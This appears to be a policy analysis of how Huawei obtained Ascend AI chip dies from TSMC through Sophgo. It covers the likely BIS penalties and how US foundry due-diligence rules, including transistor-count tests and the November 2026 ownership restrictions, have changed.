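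Their spending figure of $500 million can be used as a rough check on the count of 2.9 million dies. Industry estimates put a 7 nm wafer at about $10,000, so $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, or 4 million in total. For 2.9 million to be usable, the yield would have to be a little over 70%. That's high for such a large die but possible on a mature process, because AI chip designers include spare cores and can switch off faulty ones.

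The think tank IFP gives a larger figure, more than 3 million, but that includes dies TSMC made for all Chinese companies' AI work, some of them legally. The higher estimate for Huawei alone, 2.9 million, seems more likely. It is consistent with the figure officials gave CSIS, which was only a minimum.

Huawei can't turn every pair of dies into a working 910C. Joining two large dies and their memory in one package sometimes ruins all of them. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived this step, while Epoch AI assumes 80%. If Huawei had used all its TSMC dies in 910Cs, it would have ended up with these numbers of processors:

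| TSMC dies | No packaging losses | 80% survive | 75% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 750,000 |
| 2.9 million | 1,450,000 | 1,160,000 | 1,090,000 |

In practice, Huawei put many of the dies into 910Bs, which need only one each. Patel, Nishball and Xie split the 2.9 million dies between 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That split doesn't allow for losses, so Huawei must have finished fewer processors.

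CSIS reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that a 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a trained model. (The H100 has the same processor die as the H200 but less memory.) A million 910Cs would therefore match about 600,000 H100s at this task. For comparison, CSIS reports that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024.

### How long the stock lasted

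TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, but Huawei was still shipping processors with TSMC dies a year later. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had obtained a 910C and finished a first analysis. The technology site Notebookcheck later reported that the 910C contained TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer one.

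*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls the stockpile a "die bank" and credits it with supplying Huawei through 2024 and 2025. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecasts 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. At one die per 910B and two per 910C, those two years needed about 2 million good dies, or around 2.5 million with packaging losses. SMIC supplied some of them. A stock of 2.9 million would therefore have lasted into 2026, which fits the paper's September 2025 forecast that it would run out within nine months.

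Epoch AI also concludes that Huawei used much of its foreign stock in 2025, and projects that the rest will run out during 2026. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, smaller than the two in the 910C. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei made them smaller because it expected to depend much more on SMIC, where large dies often fail. A foundry that discovers a diversion can stop further shipments, but in this case the dies TSMC had already shipped kept Huawei supplied for well over a year, and Huawei's stock of imported memory mattered as much.

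Huawei may still have other routes to TSMC. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis mentioned a rumour that another intermediary was buying wafers for Huawei, but said it couldn't verify this. By September, Patel and colleagues believed that shell companies were ordering Huawei's network switch chips from TSMC, and that TSMC had also made a server processor for Huawei on the 5 nm node. They have published less evidence for these claims than exists for the Ascend dies. If they are right, the thresholds for AI chips would probably not have caught these orders, since switches and ordinary server processors normally fall outside 3A090. That leaves the footnote 1 rule, which depends on TSMC having reason to suspect that Huawei is involved.

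### What TSMC could have noticed

TSMC could measure the die before making any wafers, because the design file contains its exact dimensions. At 665 square millimetres, the die was more than four fifths the size of the H200's. Companies rarely pay for that much advanced silicon except in data-centre processors, which are mainly used for AI, networking and general computing. The connections for high-bandwidth memory along the edges of the die would have narrowed the possibilities further.

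The speed is harder to judge from the file, but it can be calculated from Huawei's later products. Patel, Nishball and Xie describe a Huawei system with 384 910Cs that performs 300,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 390 trillion per die, which gives a TPP of about 6,250 and a performance density of 9.4. A single die therefore exceeded both limits for a controlled AI chip, a TPP of 4,800 and a performance density of 5.92.

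Heim argued on similar grounds that TSMC should not have made the chip for any company headquartered in China. Sophgo was openly Chinese, so by his argument TSMC should have refused the order even if it hadn't detected Huawei's involvement. TSMC has two possible defences. Sophgo may have told it that the chip was slower than it was, or that it wasn't for data centres. And until mid-November 2023, US rules covered a chip only if it also had very fast links to other chips, so TSMC may have been allowed to make any early batches for Sophgo as long as it had no reason to suspect Huawei.

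TSMC had also manufactured a similar design, the original Ascend 910, for more than a year, and photographs compared by Tom's Hardware show how much the later die resembles it. The site was too confident in October 2024 in calling it "impossible" for Huawei to get such a complex design past TSMC through an intermediary. Huawei had changed the number of cores, so a simple automated comparison would not have matched the two design files, and TSMC's contracts may have ruled out a closer look. Still, an engineer who had worked on the 910 might have recognised the general layout, and after the teardown TSMC had little trouble matching the Huawei die to Sophgo's order.

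The volume should have raised the most doubt. If the estimates are right, Sophgo, a company founded in 2020, ordered nearly three times as many large AI dies as the number of H20s Nvidia shipped to China in 2024. Three million data centre processors need buyers, servers and a lot of scarce memory, and Sophgo had no known business on that scale. TSMC could have asked who was buying the finished products and which company was packaging them. But $500 million was only about half a percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue, and a large order for idle machines was welcome after TSMC had told investors in 2023 that demand for its 7 nm lines was weak.

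Sophgo's background made the order look less strange, but it didn't explain a die of this size. Bitmain had been a major buyer of TSMC wafers for its mining chips, so TSMC was used to large orders from the people behind Sophgo, but mining chips are tiny. Sophgo also designed AI chips, mostly for cameras and other small devices.

An expert quoted in GZERO Media's *US takes a close look at TSMC and Huawei* doubted that TSMC had knowingly supplied Huawei, given the legal and political risk and the $6.6 billion in US subsidies it was due to receive. No public evidence contradicts this view. It seems more likely that TSMC checked whether the customer was on a list of restricted companies, accepted the customer's description of the chip, and had no one responsible for asking whether the order as a whole made sense.

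### The US investigation and the size of a possible fine

The Commerce Department was still investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo in April 2025, when sources told Reuters that the penalty could exceed $1 billion. TSMC said it was cooperating. In such cases BIS usually sends the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have announced a charge or a settlement. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in April 2025 that TSMC was being fined $1 billion, and Notebookcheck later wrote that it had been fined, but both seem to have mistaken a possible penalty for an actual one. BIS still has time to act, because the government generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty.

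The $1 billion figure is based on the maximum civil fine BIS can impose for each violation, which is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Transactions worth $500 million could therefore bring fines of up to $1 billion.

Most companies pay much less than the maximum. BIS's penalty guidelines set a starting amount that depends on whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily and whether BIS considers the case egregious, for example because managers acted recklessly or hid what they were doing. Officials then adjust the amount for such things as cooperation and the company's compliance record. For $500 million of illegal sales, the starting amounts would be:

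| | Voluntarily disclosed | Not voluntarily disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $250 million | Up to $500 million |
| Egregious | Up to $500 million | Up to $1 billion |

TSMC notified the Commerce Department before the story became public, but its disclosure may not count as voluntary. A disclosure doesn't qualify if the government has already learned much the same facts from someone else and begun investigating. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) notes an earlier report that the department was looking into whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. Whether TSMC's disclosure came before the department's inquiry could make a difference of hundreds of millions of dollars to the company.

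The German company Robert Bosch received a penalty at the lower end of BIS's scale. Between September 2020 and September 2024, it sold Huawei motion and pressure sensors and some automotive software in 109 transactions worth $72,369,361. Bosch disclosed the sales itself, and in June 2026 it agreed to pay $36,184,680, half the value of the exports (Holland & Knight, 2026), which matches the most lenient category. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute, and Bosch agreed to give up its profits of $11,430,098, though the government suspended most of that payment.

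A Bosch employee made the basic mistake of advising that the company's products contained too little American content for US rules to apply, when the test was the equipment used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) describes how several suppliers tried to correct this. In September 2020 an outsourced packaging and testing company warned Bosch that its machines probably brought the sensors under the rule, and it repeated the warning when Bosch replied with a vague assurance. In 2023 a chip manufacturer that Bosch was considering said it could not supply parts for Huawei products without a licence, and the head of the Bosch subsidiary concluded that this made the manufacturer unsuitable.

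Employees also signed several certificates promising not to pass chips to companies under footnote 1 of the Entity List. They later explained that they hadn't realised Huawei was one of them. The suppliers had understood the law and asked for the right assurance, but they relied on the signed certificates. A certificate gives a foundry even less protection when the customer intends to deceive it.

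BIS could reasonably treat TSMC more harshly than Bosch, because AI processors matter far more to US policy than motion sensors. But Bosch knew it was selling to Huawei, and TSMC may not have. Seagate, an American hard drive maker, also knew. In 2023 it paid a penalty of $300 million, or about 27% of the value of the more than $1.1 billion in drives it had shipped to Huawei. At the same percentage, TSMC's penalty would be about $135 million.

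Even the maximum fine would be a little over two days of TSMC's revenue at its mid-2026 rate. If the Sophgo wafers earned the company's average gross margin for 2024, about 56%, TSMC made around $280 million on them before overheads. A fine at Bosch's rate would be $250 million, slightly less than that profit. The maximum fine would outweigh the profit only if TSMC expected at least a 28% chance of paying it, and in this case the discovery depended on an outside firm happening to buy the right processor. Fines on this scale give a foundry less reason to examine its orders than the threat of losing US subsidies, equipment or customers, though that threat would be hard for the United States to carry out against TSMC.

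## The foundry's test for an unfamiliar advanced chip

When an unknown company asks a foundry to make a 7 nm chip, the foundry has to decide before a working sample exists whether the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the US category for the most powerful AI chips. Until the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the default, the foundry could accept the customer's figures unless something about the order looked wrong.

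### What a foundry can learn from a design

The foundry knows the process node and the die area for certain. It can estimate the number of transistors from these, and software can count them more exactly from the design file.

The chip's speed is much harder to work out. Total processing performance (TPP) depends on the number of multiplying units, the bit length of the numbers they multiply and their clock speed. Suppose a 700-square-millimetre die has 120,000 units, each doing one 16-bit multiply-and-add per clock cycle. At a billion cycles per second, the chip does 120 trillion of these operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 120 × 16 = 3,840 and its performance density is about 5.5, which puts it just outside 3A090.a. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, the TPP is 5,760 and the chip is inside 3A090.a. The designer could sell the same die at either speed, and could also switch off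 some of the units after manufacture.

Even counting the units takes effort, because design software scatters their circuits among millions of others and the customer can remove the labels before handing over the design file. Some contracts also forbid the foundry from trying to count them.

### Why the 2023 warning sign failed

BIS first tried to help foundries in October 2023 by issuing a set of warning signs, called red flags. Under Red Flag 19, a foundry had to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer claimed about its speed, and ask about the end use, the buyer and the destination. If the answers left doubts, the foundry was supposed to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

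The threshold of 50 billion transistors was too high. The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips with fewer transistors can exceed the limits for 3A090.a, and that the warning sign did not help foundries check customers' claims about those chips. For example, Nvidia's L4, a small data centre processor, has 35.8 billion transistors and uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, so it meets neither condition of the warning sign. But its published speed gives a TPP of about 1,940 and a performance density of 6.6, which puts it in 3A090.a.

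The warning sign also depended on whether the product would contain HBM, which a foundry that ships bare dies may never find out. Because BIS had published the threshold, anyone trying to evade the controls knew to stay below it.

Changing the number would not have fixed the main weakness, which was that the customer's claim stood unless the foundry found a reason to doubt it. A customer that kept its transistor count down and lied consistently about speed would face no further questions.

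### How the 2025 rule reversed the burden

The new rule added Note 1 to the definition of 3A090.a. Under the note, a foundry or an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) must presume that any advanced logic chip it wants to ship is a 3A090.a chip "designed or marketed for datacenters". A logic chip counts as advanced if it is made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors at any node. Foundries name their own nodes, partly for marketing, so BIS tied the definition of 16/14 nm to an industry roadmap from 2016.

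Because of the wording about data centres, a customer cannot claim the exemption for other uses just by telling the foundry that its processor is for gaming computers.

The presumption covers a huge number of harmless chips, including almost every recent phone processor, but it binds only foundries and OSATs. A distributor that buys the finished chip can classify it by its actual speed, and finished servers fall under separate categories.

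A foundry that can't overcome the presumption for a chip has to follow all the licence requirements for 3A090.a. In January 2025 those applied worldwide, even to a delivery from TSMC to a customer in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accidentally published a table that left 3A090.a out of the worldwide requirement, and corrected it in February. In November 2026 BIS removed that requirement. A foundry now seems to need a licence for a chip still under the presumption only where another rule calls for one, for example because the chip is going to Malaysia or the customer has a Chinese parent company.

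The foundry can overcome the presumption with a statement about the chip's speed from a designer that BIS accepts, or with a statement about its transistor count from the company that packages it, either the foundry itself or an approved OSAT.

### Taking a designer's word

The foundry can rely on a datasheet instead of taking its own measurements if the datasheet comes from an approved or authorized designer and shows that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.

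Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted and listed. The original list had 33 companies, most of them American. It included Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, as well as defence contractors such as Raytheon and L3Harris. It also included MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi from Japan, and Infineon, NXP and Nokia from Europe. The AI chip start-up Groq was not on the list.

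Being on the list also helps with chips that are controlled. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception lets companies move controlled chips between factories without a licence. Under the January 2025 rule, it covers a 3A090.a chip only if an approved or authorized designer designed it.

To join the list, a company applies to BIS, and a committee of US agencies reviews the request. The applicant must describe its owners, any ties to governments or armed forces, and the advanced chips it expects to design. It must also give the physical address of every site and agree to inspections by US officials. The committee considers the applicant's record on export controls and its ability to prevent diversion. It can later suspend or revoke its approval. A refusal doesn't create a new licence requirement, so an honest company risks little by applying.

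Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo can't apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that they might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) confirms that the list contains no mainland Chinese companies.

BIS created the category of authorized designer for companies not on the list, because vetting every chip company in friendly countries before the rule took effect would have taken far too long. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS considers lower risk. Those groups include Japan, South Korea and most of Europe but not Israel or Singapore, so an Israeli start-up has to seek approval or rely on its chip's transistor count. Neither the designer nor its ultimate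 parent can be in Macau or an embargoed country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

### What foundries ask and report

The foundry completes a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions for each authorized designer. Some would expose a hastily created shell company: whether the customer lacks a website, has a phone number with the wrong country code, or uses an email address from another domain. Others concern the order, such as whether the quantity is out of proportion to the company's size, whether the final destination is a freight company, or whether the customer is paying more than the market price. The foundry must also check whether the customer's senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on a US restricted list.

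A "yes" is a warning sign that the foundry has to resolve before going ahead. The questions about quantity and managers are the most useful against a well-funded front company, which can easily set up a website and a local phone number. An honest answer to the quantity question would have flagged Sophgo's orders.

The foundry sends the form to BIS in a quarterly report, along with the names of the controlled or presumed controlled chips it made for the designer and the quantities sold. The reports don't cover approved designers.

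These reports help investigators more than they help to stop shipments. One quarter runs from 1 February to 30 April and the report is due 30 days later, so BIS may not learn of a shipment made on 1 February until the end of May. BIS estimated that there would be 1,704 new applications, reports and related submissions, and that they would take 385 hours in total. That is about 14 minutes each, which is hardly enough time to investigate who owns a company.

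The form and the reports are required for authorized designers. Note 1 doesn't require them for a customer whose chip passes the transistor test, even though BIS may know less about that customer.

### The deadline for authorized designers

On 7 April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed a tightening of the authorized category from 13 April to 31 December 2026. The extension was meant to give companies more time to apply for approval and BIS more time to process the applications. Once the change takes effect, only companies that have applied will qualify, and each will lose its authorized status 180 days after applying. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and add 20 companies to the approved list.

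Until the end of the year, a Japanese start-up can vouch for its own chip even if no US official has vetted the company. Its foundry has to complete the form and report the sales, but the start-up itself states the chip's speed. BIS is relying on the company's home government and the penalties for lying.

After the deadline, Note 1 could penalise companies that applied early, because the 180 days run from the date of the application. For a company that applied on 1 May 2026, they would run out by the end of October, and it would have no authorized status on 1 January 2027 unless BIS had approved it by then. A company that applies on 31 December would keep its status until 29 June. A summary in the April notice suggests that applicants get 180 days after the deadline, which would be fairer but doesn't match Note 1.

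Companies also can't be sure that BIS will finish within 180 days. If it doesn't, a designer in good standing loses the right to vouch for its chips, and its foundry has to use the transistor test instead.

### Clearing a chip by its transistor count

The transistor test doesn't require anyone to trust the designer. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries and Macau, it can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package has few enough transistors. An approved OSAT can make the same attestation when it packages the chip. The original list of approved OSATs had 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the packaging specialists Amkor and ASE.

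The limit depends on when the export takes place and whether the package contains HBM:

| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Note 1 gives no separate figure |
| 2029 onward | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

Read literally, Note 1 raises the limit for a chip without HBM to 35 billion in 2027, lowers it back to 30 billion in 2028 and raises it to 40 billion in 2029. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years. Another paragraph of the note has the comparison backwards, so on its own it would make foundries presume that chips *below* the limits are restricted. BIS's explanation of the rule makes the intended meaning clear, but BIS left both mistakes in when it reissued the note in February 2025 to correct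 the licence table.

The test uses the aggregated approximated transistor count, which is the total for all the advanced logic dies in the package. It excludes memory dies and dies from older nodes. The company can choose between two methods of approximating the count for each die.

A quick test is to multiply the die's area by the highest number of transistors that the node can fit into a square millimetre. The result is usually too high, because real chips never reach that density everywhere, so a chip passes if the result is under the limit. A common estimate for TSMC's 7 nm process is 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so any 7 nm die smaller than about 330 square millimetres passes. At 16 nm the density is only about 29 million, and a die would have to exceed 1,000 square millimetres to fail. Lithography machines can't expose an area that large at once, so a package with a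 single ordinary 16 nm die always passes.

For borderline cases, Note 1 allows the company to count transistors in the design file with standard checking software. The software identifies a transistor wherever a gate shape crosses a strip of active silicon, so the count doesn't require working out what the circuit does. Counting transistors intrudes less on the designer's secrets than analysing the chip's speed, though a strict contract might still forbid it.

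Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor announced in May 2025, shows why the second method is needed. The Chinese company says the chip has 19 billion transistors on 109 square millimetres and is made with TSMC's 3 nm technology. Published estimates of the maximum density at 3 nm range from about 215 million to nearly 300 million transistors per square millimetre, so the quick method gives a count between 23 and 32 billion. A count from the design file would show the chip is well under the limit.

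In November 2026 BIS closed both transistor routes to some designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Morrison Foerster explains that whether the routes are closed to such a designer depends on where it or its ultimate parent is based.

### The Ascend die under both tests

The 7 nm die that TSMC made for Sophgo, at about 665 square millimetres, is a good trial for the two tests. Its transistor count isn't public, but other 7 nm AI processors give a plausible range. Nvidia's A100 has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or about 66 million per square millimetre. Google's TPU v4 has 22 billion on a die that Google describes as smaller than 600 square millimetres, or 37 million or somewhat more per square millimetre.

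| Assumed density per mm² | Transistors on a 665 mm² die | 2023 warning sign | 2025 transistor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 million (the node's maximum) | 61 billion | Applies, if the foundry knows about the HBM | Fails |
| 66 million (as in the A100) | 44 billion | Doesn't apply | Fails |
| 37 million (as in the TPU v4) | 24 billion | Doesn't apply | Passes |

If the die was as dense as the A100, it had about 44 billion transistors, and TSMC could have made it without triggering the old warning sign. That fits BIS's finding that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could be powerful enough to need a licence. The new test would have stopped the die, and Sophgo couldn't have vouched for it because it was a Chinese company.

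The bottom row is more worrying because a die with the same area and a sparser layout would fail the quick method by a factor of two, then pass once someone counted its transistors properly. Note 1 offers the second method for "edge cases", and a cautious foundry might refuse to use it because 61 billion is far above 30 billion. But the note doesn't define an edge case, and a customer with a large order would certainly ask for a count.

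### Is transistor count a fair stand-in for speed?

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that a product under the limit is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. Published figures for five data centre processors only partly support this. All five come from approved designers, whose chips don't need the transistor test, but a similar chip from an unfamiliar company would need it.

| Processor | Transistors | TPP | Performance density | In 3A090.a? | Below 30 billion? |
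|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 22 billion | 4,400 | At least 7.3 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI100 | 25.6 billion | 2,950 | 3.9 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia L4 | 35.8 billion | 1,940 | 6.6 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H20 | 80 billion | 2,370 | 2.9 | No | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 80 billion | 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes | No |

The test gives the wrong answer for two of them. It would hold back the H20, because the transistors Nvidia switches off are still on the chip. This is the less serious mistake, since the designer can apply for approval or a licence. The test would also hold back large server processors such as Amazon's Graviton3, which has 55 billion transistors but does far too little arithmetic to be a 3A090.a chip.

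The test's failure on the TPU v4 is more serious. Google used thousands of these chips to train large AI models, and they have HBM and exceed the limits for 3A090.a, but they would still pass a test based on transistor count. The H200 and the TPU v4 both deliver about 200 units of TPP per billion transistors, compared with about 30 for the H20. At 200 per billion, a chip with just under 30 billion transistors could reach a TPP of nearly 6,000, well above the main threshold of 4,800.

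Such a chip would have a little over a third of the H200's speed, so a buyer would need almost three times as many. This would add real costs for servers, electricity and networking, but Huawei accepted similar costs with its own processors. Few products outside AI and scientific computing need HBM, so BIS could reduce the problem by setting a lower limit for packages that contain it. However, the 30 billion limit is the same with or without HBM, which matters only for the higher limits that apply from 2027.

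Those higher limits will allow other chips to pass. A processor like the L4, with 35.8 billion transistors and no HBM, fails the test today but would pass in 2029 even if BIS left the definition of 3A090.a unchanged. BIS probably raised the limits because ordinary processors gain transistors with every generation, but AI processors gain them too, so the test becomes less strict each time the limit goes up.

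There is some evidence that AI chips did pass the test. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the rules changed on 19 November 2026. TSMC had been allowed to check the computing power and other features of certain Chinese designs to see whether they fell outside the controls. Reuters couldn't verify the manufacturing arrangements, and many AI chips are legitimately below the limits, so the report doesn't prove that the test failed. It does mean that Chinese AI companies could use advanced foundry lines for nearly two years after BIS introduced the presumption.

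A foundry can therefore reasonably use transistor count to clear phone processors and other modest chips quickly. But the count is a poor way to judge a large die with HBM, and the foundry already has better clues in the memory connections and the size of the order.

### The industry's objections

Chipmakers complained mostly that the rule catches harmless chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US industry by revenue, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that such chips were unlikely to be used for AI training.

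That limit is riskier than it sounds. At 200 units of TPP per billion transistors, a chip with 8 billion transistors could reach 1,600, the lower threshold for 3A090.a, and on a modern node such a small die would easily exceed the density limit too. The exemption would also remove the requirement for a trusted packager, so a customer could have a company that BIS had never vetted join several small dies together. The association seems to have anticipated this, and suggested as a fallback that the exemption cover only chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as die-to-die connections. This narrower version would still exempt many simple chips, with little risk.

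The association also wanted relief for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A typical batch yields a few hundred dies of each design. The association proposed a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer for each production run. If every die were as fast as the one in Huawei's Ascend processors, 600 of them would equal about 240 H200s, enough to be useful to a laboratory but far fewer than a modern AI data centre uses. Because the cap would apply to each run, a customer could get more dies by booking one run after another, so an annual cap would be needed to limit the total.

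Its case for exempting a foundry's own test chips is stronger. Foundries make these to check their manufacturing process and sometimes send them out to be packaged and returned. There is no outside designer who could lie about the chips, and the foundry keeps the finished chips.

The association also asked BIS to leave dummy transistors out of the count. These do nothing electrically but keep the surface even during manufacture. The change would affect only the count from the design file, because the quick method doesn't use the design. Note 1 refers to "both active and passive" transistors, which probably includes dummies, though BIS didn't say so explicitly. Leaving them out would make the count a better guide to what the chip can do. It would also lower the total for every chip, including AI processors close to the limit, so BIS would need to lower the limit to keep the test equally strict.

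Another objection was about timing. When an approved OSAT does the packaging, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before shipping the wafers. But the attestation has to describe the final package, which doesn't exist yet, so the OSAT can only vouch for what the customer plans to build. The association asked BIS to drop the attestation for shipments to approved OSATs, which would solve the paperwork problem but remove the check. A better fix might be a provisional statement before shipment and a second one after packaging.

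The association also noted that the rule doesn't say whether approval of a company extends to its subsidiaries. It wanted wholly owned subsidiaries of approved US companies to qualify wherever they are, arguing that the parent is responsible for their compliance and that foreign competitors would otherwise take the work. This would be convenient for a company with dozens of legal entities, but it would let a subsidiary in China vouch for chips based on its American parent's reputation. BIS excludes companies with Chinese parents because it fears that China could pressure them, and an American company's subsidiary in China could face similar pressure.

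## Refusing designers by ownership and location

On 19 November 2026 BIS stopped letting foundries clear an advanced chip by showing that it has few enough transistors if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in China, Malaysia or any of several dozen other countries. The change excluded many of the designers who had relied on the transistor test. It followed 18 months in which foundries could not be sure how much of the January 2025 rule still mattered.

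### The doubt after May 2025

The foundry presumption determines only which category a chip belongs in. Whether a chip in that category needs a licence depends on other provisions, and in January 2025 the main one was the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. Foundries had to comply with the presumption from 31 January, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

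Suppose TSMC was making a 7 nm die that month for an unknown company in Taipei, and the die had too many transistors to avoid the presumption that it was a 3A090.a chip. If the customer had no Chinese parent, the licence requirement for delivering the die within Taiwan came from a provision that BIS had just promised not to enforce. The presumption still applied, but it no longer seemed to have any effect on such a sale.

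Sales to China raised a different problem because the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced an older list of restricted countries with a worldwide requirement. When BIS set that requirement aside, it wasn't obvious that the old list came back. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity until November 2026 about parts of the rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into law. TSMC was under investigation over Sophgo for at least part of this time, so it had good reason to be cautious whatever the rules meant.

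The argument became public in mid-2026. On 31 May BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences for advanced AI chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) then reported that an 18-month enforcement gap might have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H200, without licences. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. In July Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand information about what she called a failure to enforce the AI chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

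In August Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to confirm that foundries still had to check their orders. He argued that foundries should investigate whether an order comes from a front for a sanctioned company, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *美의회, 中 첨단칩 우회 확보 차단 이행 촉구* (2026). If he thought the duty needed confirming, a compliance officer in Hsinchu or Suwon could reasonably have been unsure about it too.

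### What the November rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the new rule (91 Fed. Reg. 74970) on public display on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Most of it concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, so the foundry change is easy to miss. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), doesn't mention foundries. It says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule and helped write it, which is unusual for an export regulation.

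In its summary of the rule, BIS says it is reducing the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence. The aim is to let the US government oversee companies from those places that use advanced factories in third countries. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), from the South Korean technology newspaper ETNews, two of the three original routes no longer work for designers in the listed countries: the foundry's own attestation and the approved packager's attestation. The only remaining route is a datasheet from an approved or authorized designer.

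The list combines three country groups from the US export regulations with five new countries. Group D:1 contains countries that BIS restricts for national security reasons, D:4 those it restricts over missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. China is in all three. The new countries are Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be used for diversion. The Commerce Secretary can extend the licence requirement to more countries.

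A designer is caught if either it or its ultimate parent is in one of these places. A Chinese company therefore can't escape by ordering through a subsidiary in Germany, and a German company's Singapore subsidiary may be caught as well. Combined with the conditions for approved and authorized designers, the change produces this pattern:

| Where the designer and its ultimate parent are | Can vouch for its chips as an authorized designer | Can use the transistor test | Can apply to become an approved designer |
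|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, most of Europe | Yes, with tighter conditions from 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| A country on none of the lists, such as the Philippines | No | Yes | Yes |
| The five added countries, and D:1 or D:4 countries not under embargo | No | No | Yes |
| China, Macau and other embargoed countries | No | No | No |

The transistor test probably still applies to Israeli start-ups. Israel is in group D:4, but the licence requirement that BIS introduced in 2023 excluded countries that also belonged to certain groups of friendlier countries, and Israel is in one of those. BIS applies the foundry change to destinations that require a licence.

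Unlike Chinese designers, those in the five added countries can ask BIS for approval. A Malaysian designer with a harmless 7 nm chip can apply and, if approved, vouch for everything it designs. SkyeChip, a Malaysian company that announced an AI processor for small devices in 2025, is the kind of firm that now has to consider applying. Chinese designers have to get a licence for each advanced chip or use an older process node.

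### What TSMC and Samsung stopped

TSMC told its staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times of 20 November. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable.

According to the same two people, TSMC will generally limit these designers to its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging. This is stricter than the presumption, which doesn't cover ordinary 28 nm chips. A likely reason is that the main speed threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, counts every die in a package, whatever its node. Someone could try to reach it by joining many older dies, but would need advanced packaging and fast memory for the result to be useful.

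TSMC also told staff to look more closely at where a customer operates, who its parent company and major shareholders are, which company will package the chips and how they will be shipped. These checks also cover orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia.

Samsung suspended some shipments too. The Financial Times reported on 19 November that Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers that certain deliveries would wait for US licences. According to 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, the newspaper named two of Samsung's customers, Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Samsung did not stop every chip for these companies, and nobody has confirmed how many it is holding back. Some Chinese firms had previously cleared their chips through independent packaging and testing companies, a route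 that BIS has closed.

*TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it reviewed its compliance. These designers may be companies in the five added countries, or customers whose owners TSMC had never needed to identify.

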